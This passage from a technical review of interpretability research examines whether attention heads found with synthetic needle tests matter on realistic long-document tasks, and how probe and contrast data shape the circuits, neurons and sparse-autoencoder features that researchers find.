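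Their score, however, measures attention from the question, while the other two studies measure attention during the reply. Largely the same heads could find a passage in text and in images, even if different heads read its characters. To see how much of InternVL2-8B's low overlap comes from the model, one could score it with Huangfu and colleagues' stricter rule and keep equal numbers of OCR and retrieval heads.

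## Whether heads found on synthetic tests matter on realistic tasks

To learn whether heads found with a needle test matter when a model answers questions about real documents, researchers have to test the heads on those documents. Comparing lists of heads isn't enough, because removing the heads on either of two quite different lists can reduce performance by the same amount. Which test researchers should use depends on what they mean by "matter".

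### Three meanings of "matter"

- **The model needs the head.** Removing it harms the task.
- **The head's attention is informative.** It shows which passage holds the answer, whether or not the model makes good use of it.
- **The head is worth strengthening or preserving.** The model improves when researchers boost the head, or does nearly as well when they keep it and simplify the rest.

A head can be informative even when the model fails. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a list of connections between points and asked it to follow a path through them. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on single steps fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, its QR heads still ranked the correct connection in the top 5% by attention, although the attention they gave it fell sharply. Conversely, models need copy-scored heads to repeat a needle, but in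 most comparisons these heads rank passages no better than all heads together.

### From the needle test to real documents

Wu and colleagues conclude that question answering on real documents relies heavily on retrieval heads. To reach that conclusion from heads found with a needle test, we need four premises:

1. The copying score picks out heads that perform a definite operation, which is to find a fact in the context and copy it.
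2. The realistic task needs that operation.
3. The same heads perform it on the realistic task.
4. Removing the heads harms the task because the model loses that operation, not because the removal damages the model in general.

Ablation alone rarely tests all of these. If accuracy falls a lot, the ablation may have damaged the model generally. If it hardly falls, the task may not require copying, or other heads may do it instead.

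### What the copying score picks out

*Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* reports that Wu and colleagues' code inserts a start-of-text marker, which normally appears only at the beginning of a text, right before the needle. Their paper doesn't mention this. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the marker reduced the number of heads scoring at least 0.1 from 42 to 34 and changed the order of the top five.

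The study suggests that some supposed retrieval heads, such as head 1 in layer 8, actually detect the marker, but removing the marker lowered that head's score only from 0.53 to 0.45. Attending to the marker also shouldn't raise a head's score, because the model doesn't write the marker in its reply. More likely, the marker makes the needle easier to find. The strongest head scored 0.90 with or without the marker, so the score does identify copying, but some of the weaker heads on the list may depend on a cue that real documents lack.

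### Whether realistic tasks need copying

Wu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on questions about news too recent for the model to answer from memory. GPT-4 wrote each question and answer from a paragraph of a news article. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score by 9.2% and 23.1%, while masking random heads had no significant effect. Wu and colleagues don't say in their discussion how many heads they masked for each figure, so we can't match either one to a result on the needle test. Even the larger drop is much smaller than the collapse on that test.

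These questions are more realistic than a needle in some ways but not others. The text is natural, and other sentences about the same event can act as distractors. But each answer is a single fact stated in the text, and GPT-4 wrote each question from the paragraph that answers it, so it probably reused some of the wording. Someone with a real question about a long report hasn't read the paragraph that answers it, so they may use different words, and they may need facts from several places. The news test therefore supports the claim that copying heads matter for looking up one stated fact, which is a small part of what people do with documents.

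Wu and colleagues also tested masking on MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts). Masking either retrieval heads or random heads made little difference when the model had to answer immediately. But masking retrieval heads severely reduced performance when the model wrote out its reasoning first, and the model overlooked information stated in the question.

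Wu and colleagues suggest that immediate answers come mostly from knowledge stored in the feed-forward layers. This is plausible for MMLU but less so for MuSiQue, which is designed to require facts from several passages. On MuSiQue, the model may have had some of the answers stored in its weights, other heads may have retrieved the facts, or accuracy may have been too low to fall much further.

Li and colleagues found a smaller contrast between direct answers and written reasoning in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. They masked the QR heads identified with four needle tests, some with text needles and some with images. On four benchmarks of exam and mathematics questions with images, accuracy fell by an average of 24.3 points when the model answered directly and 38.8 points when it reasoned first. They point out that a longer reply also gives the masked model more chances to make a mistake.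 The same could be true of Wu and colleagues' results, so the larger drop with written reasoning doesn't prove that reasoning requires more retrieval.

Some tasks that involve a long text don't seem to need these heads. In *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, Llama-3.1-8B answered a needle question correctly, then had to say whether it was sure. Masking up to 30 of the heads with the highest copy scores made it abandon its answer about as often as masking random heads did.

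### Whether the same heads do the work

Gema and colleagues removed 50 heads at a time from six models and tested the models on MuSiQue and BABILong. In BABILong, the model reads a story in which people move and pick up or drop objects, and has to say where an object is. One story mentions a football many times, and the right answer is the last room its carrier entered. Matching words isn't enough to find the answer, because the same people and places appear repeatedly.

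In Qwen3-8B, removing the LOCOS heads lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Across twelve comparisons (six models on two benchmarks), removing LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in accuracy in six and a drop of at least 0.10 in eight. Removing random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 in eleven of the twelve.

Removing the copy-scored heads, which Gema and colleagues found with the ordinary needle test, had mixed effects. On MuSiQue, it did more damage than removing LOCOS heads in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. On BABILong, it slightly raised accuracy in Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B and OLMo, then, the same 50 heads mattered on MuSiQue but not on BABILong, which is strong evidence that heads found on a needle test can matter for one demanding task but not another.

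The form of the answers may explain the difference. MuSiQue answers are often names, which the model has to reproduce token by token. BABILong answers are common words such as "kitchen", and only a few rooms are possible, so the model may not need to copy them. BABILong is also synthetic, so it tests whether heads transfer to a harder task rather than to a more natural one.

The LOCOS and copy-scored heads came from different scores as well as different data, so this comparison doesn't show how much the probe data matters. Gema and colleagues also removed 50 heads from every model, although Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36. Removing a smaller share of the heads could be one reason some of the larger models lost less accuracy.

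Zhang and colleagues say that copy-scored heads generalise poorly across domains, citing Zhao and colleagues' study of fine-tuning on synthetic data. In that study, head scores were similar for two kinds of question answering but very different for finding the text that supports a claim. This fits the split between MuSiQue and BABILong, since heads seem to transfer when the new task requires a similar operation.

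### Whether the harm is specific to retrieval

Li and colleagues report the largest effects on realistic documents. They masked the heads from all four of their needle tests together, then asked Qwen3-VL-8B questions about long documents (MMLongBench-Doc) and slide decks (SlideVQA), with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | No heads masked | Needle-test heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
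| MMLongBench-Doc | 48.2 | 5.7 | 32.2 |
| SlideVQA | 71.2 | 8.9 | 52.6 |

Masking random heads also lowered scores, by 16.0 points on MMLongBench-Doc (38% of the loss from masking the needle-test heads) and by 18.6 points on SlideVQA (30%). Some of the loss from masking the needle-test heads is therefore probably not specific to those heads.

The number of masked heads may be part of the reason. Each needle test contributed 58 heads, or 5% of the model's heads. On average across Li and colleagues' models, the text and image lists share 51% of their heads, so combining those two lists would give about 86 heads, or 7.5%. The other two tests can only increase this number. When Li and colleagues masked the top 10% of heads in a separate experiment, the model often repeated the same phrase until it reached the length limit.

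The way researchers remove a head may matter too. Li and colleagues set the heads' attention to zero, so the heads produced no output. Gema and colleagues used an average query, so a head still produced output but spread its attention roughly evenly over the text. They used this method to keep the signals in later layers within their usual range, and removing random heads usually did little harm.

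Li and colleagues also ran a more precise test. They left the heads working but stopped them from attending to the evidence when processing the question and the reply. The model still did much worse at finding text and image needles, even though the heads could attend to everything else. This is good reason to think that the damage comes from losing access to the evidence. They ran this test only on needles, and repeating it on documents with labelled evidence would show whether the same is true there.

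Removing copy-scored heads can also do less general damage than removing random ones. In the test that asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it was sure, masking 50 random heads produced 15 incoherent replies out of 400, while masking the top 50 copy-scored heads produced none. But the model had to write only "yes" or "no", so this is weak evidence about longer replies.

### Using attention to find pages

Li and colleagues also used the needle-test heads to rank pages from real documents by the attention they received from the question. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the top-ranked page held the evidence for 64.7% of questions, averaged over subject areas, compared with 61.8% when they used all the model's heads and 57.0% for the best dedicated search model they tested.

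The needle-test heads are informative on real pages, but 4.8 points of the 7.7-point advantage come from using the model's attention at all, and choosing heads adds the other 2.9. In ranking smaller regions within pages, such as tables and figures, choosing heads added 2.7 points. Choosing heads using questions about real pages would show whether the needle tests limited these gains.

### Strengthening or preserving the heads

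One way to make use of copy-scored heads is to discourage answers that a model would give without them. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, run the model normally and with these heads masked, then combine the two sets of probabilities:

$$\log p=(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{normal}}-\alpha\log p_{\text{masked}}+\text{constant}$$

A larger $\alpha$ penalises words that remain likely without the heads. In one version, $\alpha$ rises when the model is less certain.

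With Llama-3-8B, this version helped most when the document contradicted what the model had learned. On NQ-Swap, whose documents replace the true answer with a different name, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 66.1%. On ordinary questions with a document, it rose from 69.7% to 70.7%. On TriviaQA, where the model had no document, a version with fixed $\alpha$ gained 0.4 points. We would expect this pattern if the heads fetch information from the context. But comparing the model with a copy that hadn't seen the document raised accuracy on NQ-Swap to 74.2%, which suggests that masking the copy-scored heads removes only part of the document's influence.

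Ma and Okazaki used masking to create training data. Their method, RetMask, has the model answer ordinary chat requests twice, once normally and once with its copy-scored heads masked. It then trains the model to prefer the normal answers. As a control, they masked the same number of other heads. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's results on HELMET, a benchmark of long-context tasks, with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

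| Task | Before training | Trained with copy-scored heads masked | Trained with other heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with citations | 3.09 | 5.25 | 3.45 |
| Ranking passages | 13.73 | 18.16 | 11.38 |
| Questions about long documents | 42.69 | 43.84 | 40.93 |
| Summaries | 27.81 | 33.45 | 34.62 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 46.40 | 48.68 | 47.19 |

Masking other heads produced 0.79 points of the 2.28-point average gain, or about 35%. For summaries, masking other heads worked slightly better than masking copy-scored heads, so the improvement in summarization doesn't depend on retrieval heads. The clearest benefits are in citing and ranking passages, which both require the model to track where information came from.

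Training also strengthened the intended heads. In Llama, the average copying score rose by 0.051 among the heads that Ma and Okazaki had masked and by 0.001 among the others. In Qwen3-8B, whose copying scores are less concentrated in a few heads, masking the intended heads raised the 128,000-token average from 44.73 to 45.62, but masking random heads raised it more, to 45.86. Ma and Okazaki list their reliance on the needle test as a limitation and suggest using real data to find heads instead.

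*SEAL* (2025) proposes a more direct approach, which is to scale up the heads that specialise in long-context retrieval.

Ye and colleagues' method, DySCO, uses one group of heads to guide all the others. Before the model writes each token, DySCO averages the attention of 16 QR heads and selects the tokens in the context that receive most of it. It then adds $\log\beta$ to the attention score of each selected token in every head, before the scores become weights. If a head gives the selected tokens a share $A$ of its attention, the new share is

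$$A'=\frac{\beta A}{1+(\beta-1)A}$$

For example, with $\beta=3$, a share of 0.10 becomes $0.30/1.20=0.25$.

On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of questions about realistic long texts, and by 3.5 on CLIPPER, which uses claims about whole books. The score also rose by 3.5 points on MRCR, which tests retrieval of one conversation among many similar ones, but Ye and colleagues had used MRCR to choose the method's settings. The next table shows the effect of changing how DySCO selects tokens.

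| Method, Qwen3-8B | LongBench v2 | Path task | Multiple-choice questions on long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 43.4 | 19 | 61 |
| Random heads select tokens | 47.0 | 20 | 63 |
| QR heads select tokens once, at the start | 47.5 | 23 | 64 |
| QR heads select tokens at every step | 51.2 | 33 | 66 |

Random heads provided 3.6 of the 7.8 points gained on LongBench v2, so nearly half of that gain doesn't depend on choosing retrieval heads. The QR heads made a much larger difference on the path task, where the relevant text changes at every step.

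DySCO shows that QR heads found with Natural Questions provide a useful signal on quite different tasks. Ye and colleagues compared these heads with random heads, not with copy-scored heads or QR heads found with needle tests, so the result doesn't show that natural probe data is better than synthetic data.

Synthetic data worked well for deciding which heads to preserve in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026). Bick, Xing and Gu replaced most attention heads with state-space components, which store a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, so they are poor at looking up exact details. To choose which heads to keep, they removed each head in turn and measured how much worse the model became at finding the value paired with a given key in a synthetic list. They then trained the hybrid model to imitate the original.

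In Llama-3.2-1B, keeping 10 of 512 heads gave 95% of the original model's average score on five retrieval-heavy tasks, compared with 49% for keeping none. One of the five is the key-value task used to choose the heads. Without it, the figures are 93% and 66%. The largest gain among the other four tasks was on SWDE, which involves extracting information from web pages. The score there rose from 27.7 to 71.1, compared with 78.6 for the original model.

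This is some of the best evidence that heads found with synthetic data can be useful elsewhere. Bick and colleagues chose the heads by measuring the effect of removing them rather than by where they attend, which may have helped. But they trained the rest of the model around those ten heads, so the result shows that a model can work well with them but doesn't show that the original model relied on only them. Xiao and colleagues' passkey results are weaker evidence because their method kept a quarter to a half of all heads.

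### A clean test of transfer

None of these experiments changes only the probe data and then removes the resulting heads on several realistic tasks. Gema and colleagues came close when they ran the copying score on both needle and NoLiMa data, but nearly every head scores close to zero on NoLiMa. A clean test could work as follows:

1. Choose one model and a score that works on every probe set, such as the QR score.
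2. Build several probe sets of the same size and length. One could use needles, another natural questions that repeat the wording of the text, and a third natural questions with different wording and hard distractors. Two samples of each would show how much the lists vary by chance.
3. Keep the same number of heads from each set, and repeat the test with shorter and longer lists.
4. Remove each list while the model answers new questions from several realistic tasks, such as looking up one fact, combining facts, checking claims about a book and citing sources. As controls, remove random heads from the same layers, and include short tasks that require no retrieval.

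Let $L(D,T)$ be the accuracy lost on task $T$ after removing heads found on probe data $D$, and let $L(\text{random},T)$ be the loss from random heads. The share of the task-specific damage that the needle-test heads cause is

$$R(T)=\frac{L(\text{needle},T)-L(\text{random},T)}{L(T,T)-L(\text{random},T)}$$

where $L(T,T)$ uses heads found on separate examples of the task itself. Li, Khargonekar and Shen's small-scale comparison of letter strings with short reports gives $(8.2-0.8)/(15.2-0.8)\approx 0.51$.

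A ratio near 1 on every task would mean that needle tests are good enough for finding the heads the model needs. If the ratio were high for looking up one fact but low for combining facts, needle tests would be good for finding heads only for tasks that resemble them. The ratio means little when the denominator is close to zero, because then even heads found on the task matter hardly more than random ones. Researchers should also repeat the test with only the heads unique to each list.

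Researchers could use the same lists to test whether probe data affects how much strengthening the heads helps, for example by running DySCO with QR heads found on needles. Zhang and colleagues have already made QR lists for Llama-3.1-8B from both needles and natural questions.

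## Circuits, neurons and features found from different text

Unlike a list of attention heads, a circuit includes the connections between components, so it shows how the heads work together. A model has far more connections than heads. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) counted 80,581 connections in Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads. Many of these connections can lie close to the cut-off, where lists of heads are also least stable.

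### How circuit discovery works

Most methods use pairs of prompts that call for different answers. To study how a model matches a verb to its subject, a researcher might pair "The book on the table", which needs a singular verb, with "The books on the table", which needs a plural one. The search then has four steps:

1. For each connection, estimate how much of the model's shift from plural to singular verbs depends on the signal passing through that connection.
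2. Average these scores over all the pairs.
3. Keep the connections whose averages are furthest from zero.
4. Test the result by letting only the kept connections respond to the first prompt, while all the others carry their signals from the second.

The usual test measure is faithfulness:

$$F=\frac{m_{\text{circuit}}-m_{\text{second}}}{m_{\text{first}}-m_{\text{second}}}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the first prompt's answer over the second's. The subscripts stand for the circuit alone on the first prompt and the whole model on each prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full shift, and 0 means it reproduces none of it.

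Patching every connection separately would take too long in a large model. EAP-IG, a standard method, instead estimates all the scores from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each signal.

### Averaging can merge two mechanisms

The second step assumes the model handles every example the same way. In this invented case, the model handles type 1 prompts mainly with connections a and b, and type 2 prompts mainly with c and d. Connection f affects both types, but in opposite directions.

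| Connection | Score, type 1 | Score, type 2 | Average, equal numbers | Average, nine type 1 to one type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| b | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| c | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| d | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| e | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| f | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.32 |

A researcher who keeps the four highest-scoring connections gets a, b, c and d from the equal mixture. No prompt uses all four, and f is missing because its scores cancel out, even though it affects every prompt. With nine type 1 prompts for every type 2 prompt, the top four are a, b, f and e, and the circuit omits both of the main connections for type 2.

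In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed sums such as "10 + 50 =" with questions about which object is in which box. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with this mixed data and kept the top 5% of connections.

| Probe data | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
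| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. The merged circuit looks like the best of the three on faithfulness alone, but 55% of its connections were only in the circuit for boxes and 15% only in the circuit for sums, while 28% were in both and 2% in neither.

Researchers are unlikely to mix these two tasks by accident, but a single task can contain a similar mixture. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, subject matter or complexity, and tested each variant's circuit on related variants. They compared 136 pairs across three models. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one circuit did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27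 on questions about the eighth object.

A circuit counted as failing if its shortfall exceeded the noise from the choice of test prompts. Some of the 93 pairs with at least one failure may therefore differ only slightly. The noise estimate also leaves out how much the circuits would change with new probe prompts.

### Fresh samples from the same source

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate that varies with the sample, and note that researchers seldom report how much it varies. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measured this variation in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000, found a circuit with each sample, and calculated the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits.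 They did this separately for each sentence template, using both EAP-IG and their own method, CEAP.

Both methods move the model's input from one prompt to the other in small steps. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a connection's signal by the average gradient. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by the gradient at that step, then adds up the results. If $a_k$ is the signal at step $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient, the two scores are

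$$\text{EAP-IG}=(a_K-a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\qquad\quad \text{CEAP}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

In an example from their proof, a connection's signal rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3. The output rises by 1/3 in the first and last steps but doesn't change in the middle one. CEAP scores the connection at 2/3, which is the total it adds to the output, while EAP-IG scores it at $5/3\times 2/3\approx 1.11$. Another connection that steadily adds 1 to the output scores 1 with both methods, so EAP-IG ranks the weaker connection first.

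CEAP's circuits generally overlapped from sample to sample as much as EAP-IG's, or more. A method that always returned the same connections would have perfect overlap, so the researchers also compared faithfulness and found that neither method was consistently more faithful. Some of the sampling noise in circuits therefore seems to come from the scoring rule rather than the data.

### A change of template

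Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts written in different templates. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell into two groups. Circuits in the same group had much in common but shared almost no connections with those in the other group.

In one example, a circuit found from one prompt makes the wrong verb form more likely than the correct one on another prompt. The first prompt is "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second is "The teachers the parent", which needs a singular verb such as "likes". The circuits found from them have 712 and 754 connections, with a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the second prompt, the correct form leads by 0.12 in probability with the whole model and by 0.07 with the prompt's own circuit. With the first prompt's circuit, the wrong form leads by 0.22. Using the second prompt's circuit on the first prompt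 does much less harm, as the correct form still leads by 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the whole model.

Some difference between these circuits is unsurprising. In the second prompt, the noun that determines the verb is the last word, so the model doesn't have to fetch this information from an earlier position, as it does in the first prompt.

Training a model to use fewer connections might force it to handle all templates in the same way. Wu, Tonin and Cevher tested this with small code models trained to have mostly zero weights. When the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the average Jaccard index between circuits found with different templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on one task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on another. But circuits for different tasks also became more alike, so the models may have reused more of their parts across tasks as well as templates.

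The researchers conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because there are unlimited possible templates. This conclusion depends on whether different circuits carry out different computations, which low overlap between them can't establish on its own.

### Rare and common words

Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits do different things by varying only word frequency. Each prompt contained five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the sixth. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, based on counts in Pythia's training data. They matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition used words from all four bands.

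With three samples for each condition, they used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those whose removal barely changes the output. The table leaves out the smallest model, which often failed the task. Its last two columns compare circuits from the two lower-frequency bands with those from the two higher ones.

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Rarer-word circuits, accuracy on common words | Common-word circuits, accuracy on rarer words |
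|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

Changing the frequency band lowered the overlap between circuits by only about 0.01 to 0.03. Most of the difference between them appeared even when only the sample changed.

Despite the low overlap, the circuits mostly worked on each other's prompts. The clearest exception is Pythia-1.4B, where circuits found with common words lost accuracy on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the search kept more connections when the words were rarer. The model may still use the same computation for both, but a circuit found with common words would then capture only part of it.

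They also tested whether connections found in only one condition are specific to it. They started with the connections common to all five conditions (the common core) and added those found in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.76 on the condition they came from and by 0.73 on the others. In all four models in the table, the connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuit.

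A test that could not detect differences would also give similar results, so the researchers checked theirs by training small models on a task with two known mechanisms. A marker at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Circuits for the two mechanisms had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same mechanism. Connections specific to one mechanism didn't help with the other, so the test can detect a real difference.

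This is good evidence that two circuits can look different and do the same thing. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with circuits reliably doing better on their own frequency band in only one of five models. But the word-frequency result may not hold for templates, because a new template can change what the model has to work out, while a change of vocabulary doesn't.

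Testing methods can also hide a circuit's missing connections. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the search didn't select. In Pythia-1.4B, doing so raised the common core's accuracy by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Keeping only the examples a model gets right

Circuit researchers often discard prompts that the model gets wrong, so, as with LOCOS, the probe data depends partly on the model.

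In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) tested how much this matters. They looked for the connections that help a model predict whether a person or a thing comes next. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a thing, such as a storm. Each of four models got 45 to 50% of 9,532 such pairs right.

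They ran EAP-IG twice on each model. The first search used 500 pairs that the model had got right by a clear margin. The second used 500 such pairs from the 3,076 that all four models had got right.

| Model | Connections, model's own pairs | Connections, shared pairs | In both circuits | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,236 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 16,806 | 15,307 | 0.84 |
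| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,751 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 8,836 | 8,594 | 0.70 |

Qwen's index is lower mainly because its two circuits differ in size. Of the 8,836 connections found with the shared pairs, 8,594 (97%) are also in the larger circuit, which has 12,017. Two circuits of these sizes can't have an index above 0.74. The researchers tried a series of sizes and kept the smallest that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. The next size after 8,836 seems to be 12,017, so a small difference in faithfulness could have added more than 3,000 connections.

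When Punzo and colleagues repeated the search with different random samples, the index was between 0.8 and 1.0, so the stricter filter changed the circuits barely more than drawing a new sample did. However, the shared pairs make up 65 to 72% of each model's own pairs, so the two sets of probe data were very similar. Both searches also left out the prompts that the model got wrong or only just got right, so we can't tell from this comparison what circuit those prompts would produce.

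New text made a larger difference. On sentences from another dataset, Qwen's original circuit got 33% right, compared with 84% for the whole model. The circuits in GPT-2 and Llama, however, did at least as well as the whole models. When the answers also changed from common nouns to names, the four circuits got 5% to 52% right, while the whole models got 84% to 94%.

### Grouping examples before the search

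If averaging merges different mechanisms, researchers can try to separate the examples first. In Data-driven Circuit Discovery, Rai and colleagues score every connection on each example and record which connections make up 99% of that example's total score. They then cluster examples with similar records and use an ordinary search to find one circuit for each group.

When the data mixed different tasks, every group contained examples of only one task. Within a task, the method worked best on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed in both directions. Between 87% and 100% of their examples fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of the seven pairs, the new circuits clearly worked on different variants, and in a fifth pair the pattern was weaker. Random groups produced a similar split in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method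 wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

For the tests within a task, the researchers set the number of groups to the number of variants, which someone with unlabelled data wouldn't know. Grouping also relies on differences in connection scores, and the word-frequency results suggest that circuits can differ even when they compute the same thing. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses, which researchers can test by running each group's circuit on the other groups' examples.

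### Keeping only what survives deletion

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose keeping only the components whose selection doesn't depend on a few particular examples. They run the search 1,000 times, deleting each example with probability $p$ before every run. A component stays in the circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs. If it is absent from more than that share, the method rules it out. The method makes no decision about the rest and leaves them out too.

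A researcher can then add, remove or replace up to $r$ examples without overturning any of these decisions, where

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

The default settings for image models are $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, which give $r=1$. Replacing one example can affect only the 40% of runs that include it, so a component that appeared in 95% of the runs would still appear in at least 55%, a majority. Replacing two examples could affect 64% of the runs, so the component could lose its majority. The guarantee covers only the majority, so the component could still fall below 95% and drop out if someone repeated the whole procedure on the edited examples.

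Anani and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with EAP-IG. In one task, the model predicts who receives an object, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The certified circuit needed 12.9% of the connections to reach full accuracy, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. When the task was to complete a range of years, it needed 1%, compared with 4%. These are the best results after tuning $p$ and $\tau$ separately for each task.

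With larger probe sets, the guarantee can cover up to 59 edits, but a new template replaces every example, which is usually far more. Certification also doesn't separate mechanisms. In the invented example with connections a to f, a large, equal mixture would produce the same merged circuit in nearly every run, so a, b, c and d would all be certified. If a model has several interchangeable routes, as the results of Makou and colleagues suggest, each run might select a different one, and all of them could fail the vote.

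### Neurons that seem to change their meaning

Researchers had already found a similar problem with single neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In one dataset, the top sentences for neuron 221 suggested that it detected song titles, but this didn't hold in other datasets. The researchers call this an interpretability illusion and recommend running experiments on several datasets.

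The illusion can arise because the top sentences are only the strongest examples in that dataset. If a neuron responds to several kinds of text and the dataset contains mostly one of them, the neuron will seem to represent only that kind.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that next-token neurons are less prone to this illusion because each helps predict one particular token and so is more likely to behave consistently across contexts. The prompts came from the Pile, a collection of many datasets, and each set of top prompts included text from at least two of them. Two datasets are a fairly weak test of consistency, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

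### Features learned from different text

Sparse autoencoders offer an alternative to studying single neurons. They learn a dictionary of features from a model's activity, where each feature is a direction that may correspond to a concept. The autoencoder approximates an activity vector $x$ as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any one time. With heads and circuits, the probe data affects which existing parts a researcher selects. With a sparse autoencoder, the training text also affects which features exist to be selected.

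Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this on the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained autoencoders on the model's activity, using either web text or chat data. They then tried to use a small number of features to reconstruct the model's refusal direction, a direction in its activity associated with refusing requests.

The web-text autoencoder didn't give a sparse, interpretable reconstruction of the refusal direction. Its most relevant feature was coarse and steered the model less well than the direction itself. Training on chat data improved the reconstruction and gave better features for steering. A likely reason is that web text contains few refusals, so the autoencoder gains little from learning a feature for them. The results are preliminary and concern one behaviour in one small model.

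Two autoencoders can also learn different features from the same text. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights. Only 30% of the features were the same in one case from Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features. Low overlap between features learned from web text and chat data would therefore be weak evidence that the text caused the difference. Kissane and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it measures how well each autoencoder captures a known direction. Repeating it with several random starts for each kind of text would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

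## How the choice of contrast prompts changes what is found

The probe data for patching consists of task prompts that bring out a behaviour and contrast prompts to compare them with. Many papers call the contrast prompts "corrupted" or "counterfactual" prompts. Patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two, so rewriting the contrast prompts can change the list of heads even when the task prompts stay the same.

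### The patching effect as a formula

Zhang and Nanda compare three runs: one on the task prompt, one on the contrast prompt, and one on the contrast prompt with a single component's signal restored from the first run. Let $\mathrm{LD}$ be the logit of the task prompt's correct answer minus the logit of a wrong answer. The effect of component $h$ is

$$E_h=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{contrast}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{task}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{contrast}}}$$

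An effect of 1 means restoring the component alone brings back the model's full preference for the correct answer. A negative effect means restoring it reduces that preference. If a component produces the same output on both prompts, the third run is identical to the second and the effect is 0, even if the model relies heavily on that component.

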